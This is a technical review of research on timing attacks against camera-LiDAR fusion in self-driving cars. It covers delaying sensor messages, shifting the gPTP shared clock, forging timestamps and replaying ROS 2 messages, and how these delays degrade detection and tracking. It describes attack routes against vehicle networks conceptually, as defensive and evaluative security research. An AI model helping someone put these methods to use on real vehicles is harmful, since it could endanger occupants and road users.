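In the model of Finkenzeller and colleagues, the attacker controls a device that the sensor's messages pass through and forwards them late. This device can be any electronic control unit (ECU) on the messages' path, even one unrelated to sensor fusion. An attacker who controls no such device can flood the network so that messages queue, although this also slows other traffic and gives less control over the delay. Each message carries an authentication code, a short value, computed with a secret key, that reveals any alteration. A late message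 passes this check because its contents are unchanged.

The synchroniser pairs a late scan that has a correct timestamp with its matching image if that image is still in the buffer, and the resulting pair is old but aligned. If the image is no longer there, the scan may go unpaired. The synchroniser rejects any pair captured further apart than the tolerance window, so delaying messages cannot misalign the data by more than that. Only the length of the buffer limits how old the data can be. One of the fusion systems described earlier uses a queue of 100 messages, which holds ten seconds of images at 10 Hz. In a system without timestamps, the whole delay can become misalignment.

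Finkenzeller and colleagues consider the attack stealthy because transit times in a packet network vary anyway. This argument is convincing for a delay of a few milliseconds but less so for 200 ms, the shortest they tested. Some automotive switches, including the one in the DejaVu laboratory, guarantee bounded transit times for urgent traffic. On such a network, software could easily detect an extra 200 ms by comparing arrival times with timestamps.

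### Shifting the shared clock

An attacker can make timestamps unreliable by disrupting the protocol that synchronises the clocks. Shahriar and colleagues point out that gPTP has no built-in cryptographic authentication, so a hostile device can pose as the time source or interfere with synchronisation messages. Authentication alone would not stop all such attacks, because an attacker can also shift a clock by delaying genuine synchronisation messages. Finkenzeller and colleagues cite an experiment that disrupted PTP by lengthening an optical fibre.

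The attacker can misalign the sensor data without changing the sensor messages. The computers adjust to the false time at different speeds, so their clocks differ. If all the clocks moved together by the same amount, the pairs would stay aligned.

Shahriar and colleagues demonstrated this on a laboratory network of four Raspberry Pi single-board computers connected by an automotive Ethernet switch. One replayed KITTI camera images and another replayed KITTI LiDAR scans, both at about 10 Hz. A third ran the ROS 2 synchroniser with a tolerance window of 0.10 s. The fourth sent no sensor data and acted as the hostile time source. After five seconds of normal operation, it set the shared clock back by 0.20 s every 0.22 s for the next five seconds.

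The sensor programs could not publish a message with an earlier timestamp than the previous one, so after each backward clock step they stopped publishing until their clocks had caught up. Suppose a scan is stamped 10.00 s and the clock then drops to 9.80 s. The clock takes 0.20 s to return to 10.00 s, and the next scan is stamped 10.01 s. The two timestamps are 0.01 s apart, but the scans were captured 0.21 s apart. Because the camera's and LiDAR's computers recovered at different times, the synchroniser could pair an image from before the step with a scan from after it.

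In normal operation, true misalignment and staleness both stayed below 0.10 s. During the attack, both rose in spikes, although the timestamps of the accepted pairs still differed by less than the tolerance. This confirms on real network hardware that the tolerance window does not limit true misalignment once the clocks are wrong.

The attack was also conspicuous. If the clocks had followed every step immediately, each sensor could have published during only 0.02 s of every 0.22 s and would have been silent the rest of the time. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge these interruptions and say that an attacker can balance them against misalignment by changing the size and frequency of the steps. They measured detection accuracy in separate tests on recorded data, not on the pairs from this network.

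### Writing false timestamps

To write false timestamps, an attacker needs control of the sensor's ECU. Shahriar and colleagues describe this attacker as more powerful than one who only disturbs the clock. In a later paper, *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues assume that the attacker has compromised an ECU or part of the middleware, anywhere before the fusion computer. In both cases, the images and point clouds stay genuine, and the sensor can keep sending them in real time.

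The group also tried this on the laboratory network. Six LiDAR messages carried correct timestamps, and the next eleven carried timestamps 5 s too late. The scans were current, but the synchroniser matched them with the wrong camera images.

The direction of the timestamp error determines which sensor's data is old. A scan captured at 10 s but timestamped 15 s can pair only with an image from about 15 s, so it waits in the buffer and is 5 s old when the computer fuses it. If the same scan were timestamped 5 s, it would pair with an image from 5 s, provided that image was still in the buffer, and the image would be old. The true misalignment is 5 s in both cases, but most of the models tested so far lose far more accuracy from an old scan than from an old image.

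An error of 5 s illustrates the mechanism but is easy to detect, because the fusion computer receives messages with timestamps several seconds ahead of its own clock. An error of 100 or 200 ms would be harder to detect.

### Replaying old messages as new

Shahriar and colleagues also describe an attacker who has joined the vehicle's ROS 2 network. Because ROS 2 does not check identities by default, a hostile program can record a sensor's messages and republish them later under the sensor's name with current timestamps. The sensor usually keeps working, so genuine and replayed scans arrive on the same topic. The synchroniser uses whichever scan has the timestamp closest to the image's.

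When the perception system pairs an image with a replayed scan, the scan is stale and the pair is misaligned. If the image is fresh, the misalignment equals the scan's delay. The effect varies between pairs because the system sometimes picks the genuine scan. Researchers used this attack in a driving simulator, and the simulated car crashed in some runs. Counting messages would reveal the attack, because the topic carries more than the sensor can produce.

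### How the two threat models differ

Finkenzeller and colleagues exclude forged messages because, they argue, an attacker who can change a message could alter the sensor data directly and do more harm than a delay would. This is a serious objection to part of DejaVu, since an attacker who controls the LiDAR's ECU could erase a car from the point cloud instead of changing the timestamp.

Shahriar and colleagues answer that timing changes are stealthier, because the point clouds are real and defences against fake content do not flag them. This is an advantage only if the vehicle has such defences. A false timestamp is also simpler to produce than a convincing false point cloud, and the attacker does not need to know how the detection model works. The objection does not apply to the clock attack, because the attacker never handles a sensor message.

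The two models also differ in how a vehicle maker could defend against them. Authenticated messages would stop an outsider from impersonating a sensor in ROS 2, but the system that Finkenzeller and colleagues attack already uses them. Their attacker is the weaker of the two, but can still succeed against more of the standard protections.

Both groups measured the loss of accuracy by shifting frames in recorded data. Finkenzeller and colleagues replaced each sample of the delayed sensor with one ⌊*Δ*/*δ*⌋ places away in the recording, where *Δ* is the delay and *δ* is the interval between samples. With an interval of 200 ms, a delay of 300 ms is rounded down to 200 ms. The tests did not include a synchroniser, so the results apply only if the attacker has already got mismatched data to the fusion model.

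### Patterns of delay

An attacker can keep the delay constant or vary it over time. Shahriar and colleagues define a constant delay as one that adds the same offset to every timestamp from a sensor throughout the attack. Their random delay draws a new error for each message, uniformly between −*Δ*<sub>max</sub> and +*Δ*<sub>max</sub>. Holding messages back can only make them later, so an attacker needs control over the timestamps to produce the full range of errors.

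A constant offset preserves the order of the messages, but random errors can change it. For example, if scans captured at 0, 100, 200 and 300 ms receive errors of +150, −20, −90 and +40 ms, their timestamps become 150, 80, 110 and 340 ms, and the earliest scan comes third. The change in order matters most for tracking, which relies on the sequence of frames.

The detection paper by Shahriar and colleagues uses seven patterns. In its "constant" pattern, the sensor's output freezes and the same frame repeats until the attack ends, so the delay grows by one frame with every new message. In DejaVu, by contrast, a constant delay does not grow. The table compares the patterns, using the detection paper's settings for all except the fixed offset and the random example.

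| Pattern | Delay of the first six messages, in frames |
|---|---|
| Fixed offset of three frames ("constant" in DejaVu) | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Frozen frame ("constant" in the detection paper) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Drift | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| Burst | 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1 |
| Random, one possible draw | 4, 0, 7, 2, 9, 1 |

At 10 Hz and a relative speed of 10 m/s, each frame of delay moves an object by 1 m. With the fixed three-frame offset, a car appears 3 m out of place but still moves normally. With the frozen frame, the car appears to stand still while the error grows, then jumps to its true position when the attack ends. Results for one kind of "constant" delay are therefore weak evidence about the other.

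Drift resembles a clock that runs slow. In the table, the delay grows by half a frame per message, so the sensor's recording effectively plays at half speed. A bursty delay resembles a congested network, with the stream freezing for three frames, running normally for two and then freezing again. The other patterns in the detection paper are jitter, where the delay varies around an average of one frame; reversal, where frames play backwards; and a pattern that imitates a processor switching between tasks. By default, each attack lasts ten frames, and attacks come at intervals of 25 frames.

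Many of these patterns also occur without an attacker. Finkenzeller and colleagues treat ordinary jitter as a special case of an attack, because an attacker can imitate random delays and can also choose when they start, how large they are and how long they last.

### Slowing the computation

All the routes so far require access to the vehicle's network. Latency attacks instead slow perception with inputs that make a model do more work than usual. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks. Many of them target non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector removes overlapping boxes that mark the same object. In common implementations, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so an image that triggers thousands of false boxes can slow this step considerably. The remaining boxes add work for the tracker, which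 has to compare every new detection with every object it already follows.

*SlowPerception* (2024), which attacks camera perception with universal image perturbations, reports an average total latency of 8.26 s across its tests, 223 times the normal value. Tracking accounts for 99.6 percent of that latency. For the physical version of the attack, which projects the pattern into the scene, Gu and colleagues report an average of 2.5 s. They also describe SlowLiDAR, which alters point clouds to slow LiDAR detectors. Its designers tested it on six detection pipelines, but only digitally, with no physical method of delivering the altered points.

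Such a slowdown can misalign the sensor data only if it occurs before fusion. In early and deep fusion, the model removes duplicate boxes after it has combined the camera and LiDAR data, so slowing that step delays the result but leaves the two inputs aligned. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and one can finish well after the other. If the late detections keep their original capture time, the fusion software can wait, drop the data or accept a pair within its tolerance, as it can when a message is held back on the network.

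There is little evidence on camera and LiDAR fusion specifically. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, reviewed 59 attacks on detection or localisation, of which researchers had evaluated only four under sensor fusion. The survey lists a difference in latency between the camera and LiDAR detectors among 12 attack routes that researchers have overlooked. Its proof of concept delayed BEVFusion's LiDAR data by one second, which tests the effect of a delay but not whether a crafted input could cause one in a fusion system.

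The closest case in the survey by Gu and colleagues is CP-FREEZER, which targets vehicles that share sensor data by radio. On a real vehicle testbed, malicious messages from another vehicle raised processing time above 3 s per frame. The attacked system combines data from several vehicles, so the result does not show that an attacker can misalign one car's camera and LiDAR data in time.

EVADE, an independent evaluation discussed by Gu and colleagues, also casts doubt on the attacks on single detectors. It tested four attacks on non-maximum suppression, which failed to transfer between versions of the YOLO object detector, or even between sizes of the same version. The researchers concluded from separate timing measurements that the attacks could not exceed a budget of 100 to 500 ms when a graphics processor performs the suppression.

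Misalignment below that budget can still do damage. With a strict threshold, 70 ms is enough to move a 4 m car out of its box at 10 m/s. Some attacks add less delay than that. Groundswell, another attack in the survey, added about 26 ms in its most aggressive setting, during which a car at the same speed moves 26 cm.

Crafted inputs also change what the sensor reports, so they lack the main advantage of a pure timing attack. In one test of SlowTrack, an attack on camera pipelines, the tracking stage slowed from about 3 ms to 140 ms, but the false objects also reduced tracking accuracy (MOTA) from 57.19 to 1.08 percent, regardless of any effect from the delay.

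An attacker can also interfere with the sensor itself. *ConfuSense* (2025) describes an attack on drones that changes a sensor's settings through messages on the sensor's bus. This stalled the software that estimates the drone's motion, and the drone crashed or strayed by more than 30 m. The attack shows that data can become stale before it leaves the sensor, although the experiment did not involve camera and LiDAR fusion.

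### Practical limits

Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker must first get into the vehicle's network, through a physical connection such as the diagnostic port, a flaw in a connected system such as the infotainment unit, or tampering during manufacture. They cite earlier research to show that such access is possible but did not break into a vehicle themselves. They also acknowledge that the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the sensors and the network, and that gathering it takes time and increases the risk of discovery.

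The evaluation included no tests on a physical vehicle, where sensor noise and delays in the steering and brakes could change the outcome. It also left out the random delays of a real vehicle network. A few milliseconds of variation would hardly affect a fixed offset of 200 ms, but could matter more for a replay, which succeeds only when the forged timestamp is closer to the image's timestamp than the genuine one is.

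The group also names frame rate as a limit, since real systems often run faster than the recorded data. An attacker would need to delay a camera that takes 30 images a second by about three frames to match a one-frame delay in KITTI.

Finkenzeller and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that an attacker can delay a sensor's data, and did not carry out a network attack themselves. They tested delays in steps of 200 ms, so they did not test shorter ones. Even a successful delay may have no physical consequence. Zhang and colleagues found that late detections lead to braking or a collision only in carefully designed scenarios, and that the outcome depends on the relative speed of the vehicles.

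## What delay does to object detection

A LiDAR scan that is one frame old can lower a fusion model's detection score by more than half, while an image of the same age often lowers it only a little. Shahriar et al. and Finkenzeller et al. both found this, in tests of six detectors between them. Their figures are easy to misread because a late scan is both misaligned with the image and out of date.

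### Losses from one frame of delay

Shahriar and colleagues tested two detectors with their published weights, MVXNet on KITTI and BEVFusion on nuScenes. They changed only the test data, delaying the camera image, the LiDAR scan or both by one to five frames. They tested only constant delays, because a detector that processes each frame separately gives the same result for a frame three steps old whether the delay is constant or random.

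| Detector and class | mAP without delay | mAP with the scan one frame late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, car | 84.1 | 9.7 | 88.5% |
| MVXNet, pedestrian | 87.6 | 34.2 | 60.9% |
| MVXNet, cyclist | 73.2 | 32.9 | 55.1% |
| BEVFusion, car | 88.8 | 30.5 | 65.6% |
| BEVFusion, pedestrian | 88.1 | 57.2 | 35.1% |
| BEVFusion, motorcycle | 75.9 | 46.6 | 38.6% |

Late images lowered detection scores much less than late scans did. MVXNet's scores hardly changed for any class, even when the images were five frames old. One frame of camera delay cut BEVFusion's car mAP by 7.4 percent, to about 82, and longer delays made little further difference. With late scans, too, most of BEVFusion's loss came with the first frame of delay, whereas MVXNet's scores kept falling as the delay grew.

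A loss of 88.5 percent in mAP does not mean that MVXNet misses 88.5 percent of the cars. A box that lands too far from its car counts against the detector twice, as a false positive and as a miss, so it lowers precision and recall together. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the correct detections survive the delay, and that confident detections are no more likely to survive than others. The delay then multiplies both precision and recall by *f* all along the curve, and the area under the curve shrinks by the square:

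AP<sub>late</sub> = *f*² × AP<sub>on time</sub>.

For MVXNet's cars, *f* is the square root of 9.7/84.1, or about 0.34. By this estimate, about a third of the cars that the model had located correctly still count as found. The model probably still outputs many of the others, but at the wrong distance.

Delay harms the detection of cars more than that of pedestrians, although pedestrians' smaller boxes leave less room for error. This difference may be due more to the traffic in the recordings than to the detector. Shahriar and colleagues do not state their IoU thresholds. With the common values of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, a detection still counts as correct if its box shifts by up to 0.7 m for a car or 0.27 m for a pedestrian, as calculated earlier. Over the 100 ms of a KITTI frame, these shifts correspond to relative speeds of about 25 and 10 km/h. Oncoming cars easily exceed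 25 km/h relative to the vehicle, and so do parked cars when it drives past them at normal speed. A pedestrian who walks past a stationary vehicle stays below 10 km/h.

### How long a nuScenes frame lasts

Shahriar and colleagues give the nuScenes delays only in frames, so a one-frame delay could mean 50 ms (if frames are scans) or 500 ms (if they are keyframes), which is a large difference for an attacker.

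The scores are more consistent with a lag of 500 ms per frame than with 50 ms. When both the image and the scan were one frame late, BEVFusion's car mAP fell to 9.6. The standard nuScenes score uses four distance limits, from 0.5 to 4 m. With a 50 ms lag, a car must move at 10 m/s relative to the sensors to fail the tightest limit and at 80 m/s (288 km/h) to fail the loosest. Even at a relative speed of 100 km/h, a car shifts by only 1.4 m and still passes two of the four limits, so a 50 ms lag could hardly remove nine tenths of the score in city traffic. With a 500 ms lag, a relative speed of 8 m/s (29 km/h) is enough to fail all four.

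One frame on nuScenes therefore most likely means half a second, unless something else went wrong with the delayed data before it reached the model. The paper does not settle this, so the half-second figure is an inference from its results. If it is correct, BEVFusion's 65.6 percent loss came from a delay five times as long as MVXNet's and was measured under a different scoring rule, so the two percentages do not show which detector is more fragile. The attack would also be harder, because half a second exceeds any usual tolerance window and the attacker would need false timestamps.

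### Old data or mismatched data

At one frame of delay, BEVFusion scored lowest when both sensors were late. This happened even though an equally late image and scan still match each other, as the pairs in its training data did.

The loss of 79 points under the two delays probably comes entirely from the age of the data, not from misalignment. The model probably detected the cars of the earlier frame about as well as usual, but the evaluation compared its boxes with the true positions in the current frame. Against the true positions of the earlier frame, the same output should have scored close to 88.8. This explanation is simpler than the one given by Shahriar and colleagues, who describe the loss as a compounding effect of the two delays.

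BEVFusion scored 30.5 when the LiDAR scan was late and the camera image was current. This was 21 points higher than its score when both were late but aligned with each other, presumably because the current image let the model correct some positions.

In both tests with a single late sensor, the image and the scan were one frame apart, but BEVFusion lost about 7 points with an old image and 58 with an old scan. This suggests that misalignment itself is not the main problem. When the image is old, the scan still supplies current positions, so the 7 points are a fair estimate of the loss from misalignment alone. The estimate is approximate because the image is behind the scan in one test and ahead of it in the other. For MVXNet, the same reasoning gives a loss close to zero, which is consistent with the earlier observation that adding a camera delay to a LiDAR delay changed almost nothing.

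An older benchmark supports this reading because it includes single-sensor detectors, which cannot suffer from misalignment between sensors. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu et al., 2022) simulated seven kinds of sensor fault on nuScenes and Waymo's dataset. One was a stuck sensor, which repeats its previous frame instead of delivering a new one. Scores fell linearly as the share of stuck frames rose from 10 to 90 percent, so the benchmark used 50 percent. It left the ground-truth boxes unchanged, since a sensor fault does not change where objects are. The table gives the mAP on nuScenes.

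| Detector | Sensors | No fault | Half the scans stuck | Half the images stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.8 | 26.1 | – |
| PointAugmenting | both | 46.9 | 25.3 | 42.1 |
| MVX-Net | both | 61.0 | 35.2 | 48.3 |
| TransFusion | both | 66.9 | 33.4 | 65.9 |
| DETR3D | camera | 34.9 | – | 17.3 |

When half the scans were stuck, the LiDAR-only model CenterPoint lost 54 percent of its score, and the three fusion models lost 42 to 50 percent. On the Waymo data, all four models lost 53 to 55 percent. A vehicle that relied on LiDAR alone would therefore be at least as exposed to late scans as one that also uses cameras.

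Late images matter little to some models, and the same benchmark suggests this is partly because the cameras contribute little to their output. TransFusion lost almost nothing from stuck images, but adding cameras had raised its nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with other measures, by only 1.5 points. When Yu and colleagues removed every LiDAR point, all the fusion models detected nothing.

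MVX-Net, which Shahriar and colleagues write as MVXNet, tolerated old images almost perfectly on KITTI. Stuck images reduced its mAP by 21 percent in the nuScenes version of the benchmark, but by under 3 percent on Waymo's data. A fusion design's tolerance of camera delay therefore varies with the data and the training, and a manufacturer would have to measure it for its own system.

Comparing the output with the present scene is the right test for safety, because a vehicle has to brake for cars where they are now, but it does not show whether the fusion itself failed. To test that, researchers could also compare the output with the true boxes from the moment the LiDAR captured the scan. A high score would mean that the model had correctly detected the objects in an old scene, while a low score would mean that the mismatch between the sensors had disrupted detection. Neither Shahriar and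 colleagues nor Finkenzeller and colleagues report such a comparison.

### Four fusion models on four drives

Finkenzeller and colleagues tested models that combine the sensors in more varied ways, and for two of them the mismatch between sensors itself worsened detection. They delayed one sensor at a time by 200, 400, 800 or 1600 ms and counted a car as detected if the IoU exceeded 0.5.

Besides the left turn described earlier, the test car made three drives. In urban traffic, it followed a line of cars at about 50 km/h while others came towards it. On the highway, it drove at about 100 km/h in an empty lane and passed a few oncoming cars. In the residential area, it made a tight right turn and then passed parked cars at less than 30 km/h. The table gives the recall at the shortest delay.

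| Model | Sensor 200 ms late | Urban | Left turn | Highway | Residential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs (late fusion) | none | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| | camera | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| | LiDAR | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| EPNet (deep fusion) | none | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| | camera | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| | LiDAR | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Frustum ConvNet (multi-stage) | none | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
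| | camera | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| | LiDAR | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| VirConv-L (early fusion) | none | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| | camera | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| | LiDAR | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

EPNet, like BEVFusion, tolerates late images but fails with late scans. CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet fail with either. Averaged over the four drives, CLOCs's recall falls from 0.92 to 0.09 with late images and to 0.08 with late scans. Frustum ConvNet's recall falls from 0.76 to 0.11 with late images and to 0.12 with late scans. In the late-image tests, the scan was current and showed every car in the right place, so the loss must come from the mismatch between the sensors and not from old positions.

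The design of the two models makes this plausible. In CLOCs, a car loses support when the proposals from the two sensors no longer line up, and Frustum ConvNet may search for the car in the wrong region.

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that delayed LiDAR scans do more harm than delayed camera images, and suggest that defences should protect the LiDAR first. At a delay of 200 ms, that difference comes almost entirely from EPNet. An attacker could do just as much damage to a system like CLOCs or Frustum ConvNet by delaying the camera instead.

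The size of the loss is harder to explain. In the residential drive, the test car covers at most 1.67 m in 200 ms. For a parked car 15 m ahead and 3 m to one side, the image boxes before and after that movement would still overlap with an IoU of about 0.6. CLOCs's recall nevertheless fell from 0.98 to 0.08 with late images. The tight turn at the start explains some of this drop, but hardly all of it. The Autoware-based pipeline of Kuhse and colleagues also requires the camera and LiDAR boxes to overlap, yet it degraded far more gently under timing errors of up to 600 ms, though its score measured agreement with its own undisturbed output. CLOCs does not recover from a mismatch because a late-fusion model receives only finished proposals, but this does not explain why such a small mismatch causes so large a loss.

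### Speed, coincidence and false alarms

In the urban drive, the three fragile models' recall stays near 0.2 for LiDAR delays of 200 to 800 ms, probably because the line of cars ahead keeps pace with the test car, so an old scan still shows them in nearly the right place. At 1600 ms, recall drops below 0.1, perhaps because the gaps between the cars have changed by then.

Finkenzeller and colleagues expected delay to harm detection more in scenes with more movement. They measured movement as the average distance, in pixels, that the centres of the cars' bounding boxes travel from one camera image to the next. By this measure, the urban drive and the left turn have more movement than the other two drives, but their results are no worse. The researchers suggest that the four drives may not differ enough in movement.

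Movement in pixels may also be a poor measure of how much a scene changes during a delay. Two cars driving toward each other at 100 km/h each close a gap of 11 m in 200 ms. Most of that movement is along the camera's line of sight, so the box in the image barely moves until the cars are about to pass. The highway drive is one of the calmer scenes by this measure, yet CLOCs found no cars there when either sensor was delayed, and VirConv-L had its lowest recall there. Relative speed in metres per second would probably predict the losses better.

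Recall sometimes recovers as the delay grows. With late images on the highway, EPNet's recall falls from 0.85 at 200 ms to 0.55 at 400 ms, then climbs to 0.62 and 0.79 at longer delays. With late scans in the left turn, CLOCs' recall rises from 0.01 at 200 ms to 0.09 at 400 ms. Finkenzeller and colleagues found from the recordings that this happens because, after a long enough delay, a different car occupies the first car's place. The detector does not track objects, and the evaluation does not check which car a box belongs to.

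Higher recall at a longer delay does not mean that the model has recovered. Suppose a vehicle drives at 30 km/h past a row of parked cars spaced 6 m apart, centre to centre. A scan that is 360 ms old shows every car 3 m too far ahead, so the boxes fall into the gaps between cars and recall drops. At 720 ms the error is 6 m, which puts each box where the next car stands. Nearly every box then coincides with a real car, and recall looks almost normal, although each box comes from the wrong car.

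Recall also ignores false alarms. Finkenzeller and colleagues put their precision figures in an appendix and comment that they follow the same trends. For EPNet with late images, they do not. On the highway, recall drops only from 0.94 to 0.85 at 200 ms, but precision drops from 0.75 to 0.32. With recall *R* and precision *P*, the number of false boxes for every 100 real cars is

100 × *R* × (1/*P* − 1).

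This gives about 31 false boxes without delay and 181 with it. In urban traffic, the number rises from about 27 to 83. In the left turn, it hardly changes. So although EPNet appears to tolerate old images, they increase its false boxes, at least where other cars are moving. The recall table does not show this increase.

The models may have been trained on some of the test frames. The group needed frames with published boxes, so it assembled the drives from KITTI's training set for object detection, and it used models that others had already trained on KITTI. Any overlap would raise the scores measured without delay and exaggerate the losses, though hardly enough to explain a fall from 0.98 to 0.01. The figures for the highway drive are the least certain because it lasts only about 30 frames, or six seconds, and contains few cars.

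### The dispute over early fusion

VirConv-L tolerates delay better than the other three models. Its average recall falls from 0.90 to 0.82 when the scan is 200 ms late, and even at 1600 ms it stays between 0.66 and 0.92 on every drive. Finkenzeller and colleagues attribute this to early fusion, which gives the model all the raw data and lets it use one sensor to make up for the other. But Shahriar and colleagues also classify MVXNet as early fusion, and it lost most of its score at a delay of 100 ms.

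Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of early fusion. By the definitions of Finkenzeller and colleagues, MVXNet is closer to deep fusion, as noted earlier. That groups it with EPNet, and detection does collapse in both models when the LiDAR scan is late. Yu and colleagues count any model that attaches image features to LiDAR points as early fusion, and their examples include both MVXNet and EPNet. Under their definition, the collapse occurs in two early-fusion models.

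Under the narrower definition, only VirConv-L supports the case for early fusion. It dates from 2023 and the other three models from 2019 and 2020, so its resilience could come from any of the improvements made in between. A test with one model of each type cannot separate the effect of the type from the effects of the models' other differences.

Also, VirConv-L may have received current LiDAR information despite the delay. The model converts the image into additional three-dimensional points, often called virtual points. A separate network places them by estimating the distance of each image pixel with the help of the LiDAR scan, so the virtual points contain LiDAR information. If they were generated once, from matching images and scans, and only the raw scan was then delayed, they would still have given the model current distances.

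The results are hard to explain otherwise. On the highway, a scan that is 200 ms old shows an oncoming car about 11 m from its true position, far beyond the 1.33 m that the IoU threshold allows for a 4 m car. VirConv-L still found 66 percent of the cars, which required accurate current distances, and images alone are a poor source of those. In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, the camera-only detector DETR3D reached an mAP of 16.2 for vehicles on the Waymo data, even though the group had lowered the IoU threshold to 0.3 for it.

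Virtual points from matched data would also explain why the model tolerates a late camera and a late LiDAR almost equally well. Late camera data would make the virtual points old but leave the raw scan current, and late LiDAR data would do the reverse, so the model would have one current set of distances in either case.

The published descriptions do not settle the matter. *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks (Artifact)*, by Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, explains that their software changes the lists of frame numbers while the tests run. Neither the artifact paper nor the main paper mentions virtual points. Repeating the test with virtual points generated from the delayed scan would settle it. Until then, VirConv-L's scores are weak evidence that early fusion protects against late LiDAR data.

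### More recent tests

The six detectors in the two attack studies date from 2019 to 2023, and there is little evidence on later designs. *AsyncBEV* (2026) reports that the performance of CMT and UniBEV, two fusion detectors from 2023, fell sharply when the gap between image and point cloud capture reached 0.5 s. The published comparison uses the camera's time as the reference, and the trends were similar with the LiDAR's time.

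These results extend the finding to two more detectors, probably at the same delay as one nuScenes frame in the BEVFusion tests. They concern ordinary timing errors, without an attacker. Half a second is far longer than the delay that defeated MVXNet, so the steep fall at half a second does not show how newer detectors would handle the 50 to 100 ms that an attacker could more easily hide.

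## What delay does to tracking and driving

A detector treats every frame separately, but a vehicle also needs to know each object's direction and speed. A tracker works these out by linking detections from successive frames, so it depends on the order of the frames as well as their age. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025), a version of the DejaVu paper, reports that late camera images ruined the tracker's score while late LiDAR scans hardly changed it, the opposite of the pattern in its detection results.

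### How a tracker follows a car

Suppose a car is 20 m ahead and comes 1 m closer with every frame. The tracker stores the car's position, speed and size under an identity number. Before the next frame arrives, it predicts that the car will be at 19 m. If the detector then finds a car at 19.2 m, the tracker matches it to the stored car, which keeps its number. The tracker also updates the stored position and speed, usually with a Kalman filter, which averages the prediction and the measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

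A detection far from every prediction starts a new track, which the tracker treats as tentative until later frames confirm it. If no detection matches an existing track, the tracker keeps predicting the object's position for a few frames and then deletes the track.

The tracker in the DejaVu tests, MMF-JDT, is apparently the system that Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Need Two Detectors to Achieve Multi-Modal 3D Multi-Object Tracking*, describe. The same nine people designed both, and the undelayed scores match one version of the 2023 system to the decimal. It handles each frame as follows:

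1. A LiDAR detector finds boxes in the current scan.
2. A Kalman filter predicts where each tracked car should be now, and the system corrects the predictions for the vehicle's own motion, using GPS and inertial sensors.
3. The LiDAR detector examines the scan at each predicted position, adjusts the box and gives a confidence that a car is there.
4. The system projects the adjusted box into the camera image, where an image detector gives a second confidence.
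5. The system averages each confidence over recent frames and then takes the mean of the two.
6. Starting with the most confident track, non-maximum suppression removes new detections that overlap it, so the car keeps its old number.

The boxes therefore come from the LiDAR, and the camera mainly affects the confidence the system assigns to them. The camera can also help maintain a track when the LiDAR detector misses a distant car. Shahriar and colleagues describe MMF-JDT as a mixture of early and mid-level fusion, but it checks finished LiDAR boxes against the image, which is closer to late fusion as defined earlier.

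### Steady and random delay

A car approaching a 10 Hz LiDAR at a relative speed of 10 m/s moves 1 m closer per frame. For this example, the table compares a steady delay of three frames with a random delay of up to four.

| Frame | True distance | Distance with steady delay | Random delay, in frames | Distance with random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 33 m | 0 | 30 m |
| 2 | 29 m | 32 m | 3 | 32 m |
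| 3 | 28 m | 31 m | 1 | 29 m |
| 4 | 27 m | 30 m | 4 | 31 m |
| 5 | 26 m | 29 m | 0 | 26 m |
| 6 | 25 m | 28 m | 2 | 27 m |

With the steady delay, the car still comes 1 m closer per frame, so the predictions and the estimated speed are correct for the delayed data. The sequence breaks only when the delay starts or stops, because the car then appears to jump by 3 m.

With the random delay, the car appears to move back and forth. A simple tracker that extends the last movement would predict the car at 34 m in frame 3, but it is detected at 29 m. The errors in the next three frames are 5, 7 and 6 m. If the car is 4 m long, no predicted box touches the detected one, and the tracker may give the car a new ID each time. The speeds are also wrong. Between frames 4 and 5, the car seems to approach at 180 km/h. A real Kalman filter would smooth out some of this, but it can't recover the true order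 of the scans, because their timestamps look normal.

### The scores on KITTI

Shahriar and colleagues ran MMF-JDT on KITTI's tracking data, again with delays of up to five frames (half a second), and evaluated it on cars. The random delays in these tests ranged from zero to a set limit, so no message was early.

The table gives their results for selected delays. DetA and AssA are the two parts of HOTA, the tracking score introduced earlier. DetA measures how well the tracker detects objects, and AssA measures how well it links detections of the same object over time. All scores except the number of identity switches are percentages.

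| Delay | MOTA | HOTA | DetA | AssA | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.1 | 10 |
| Images 1 frame late | 72.4 | 67.5 | 60.8 | 76.3 | 33 |
| Images 3 frames late | 22.1 | 51.5 | 41.1 | 67.2 | 78 |
| Images 5 frames late | 7.3 | 44.7 | 33.8 | 62.1 | 107 |
| Scans 5 frames late | 80.5 | 76.1 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 12 |
| Both 5 frames late | 80.9 | 76.5 | 72.3 | 81.1 | 10 |
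| Both late at random, up to 5 frames | 32.4 | 53.7 | 44.3 | 67.6 | 77 |

Images that were three frames late reduced MOTA by 73 percent. Delaying both streams by five frames reduced MOTA by only 1.4 percent, but random delays of up to five frames in both reduced it by 60.5 percent.

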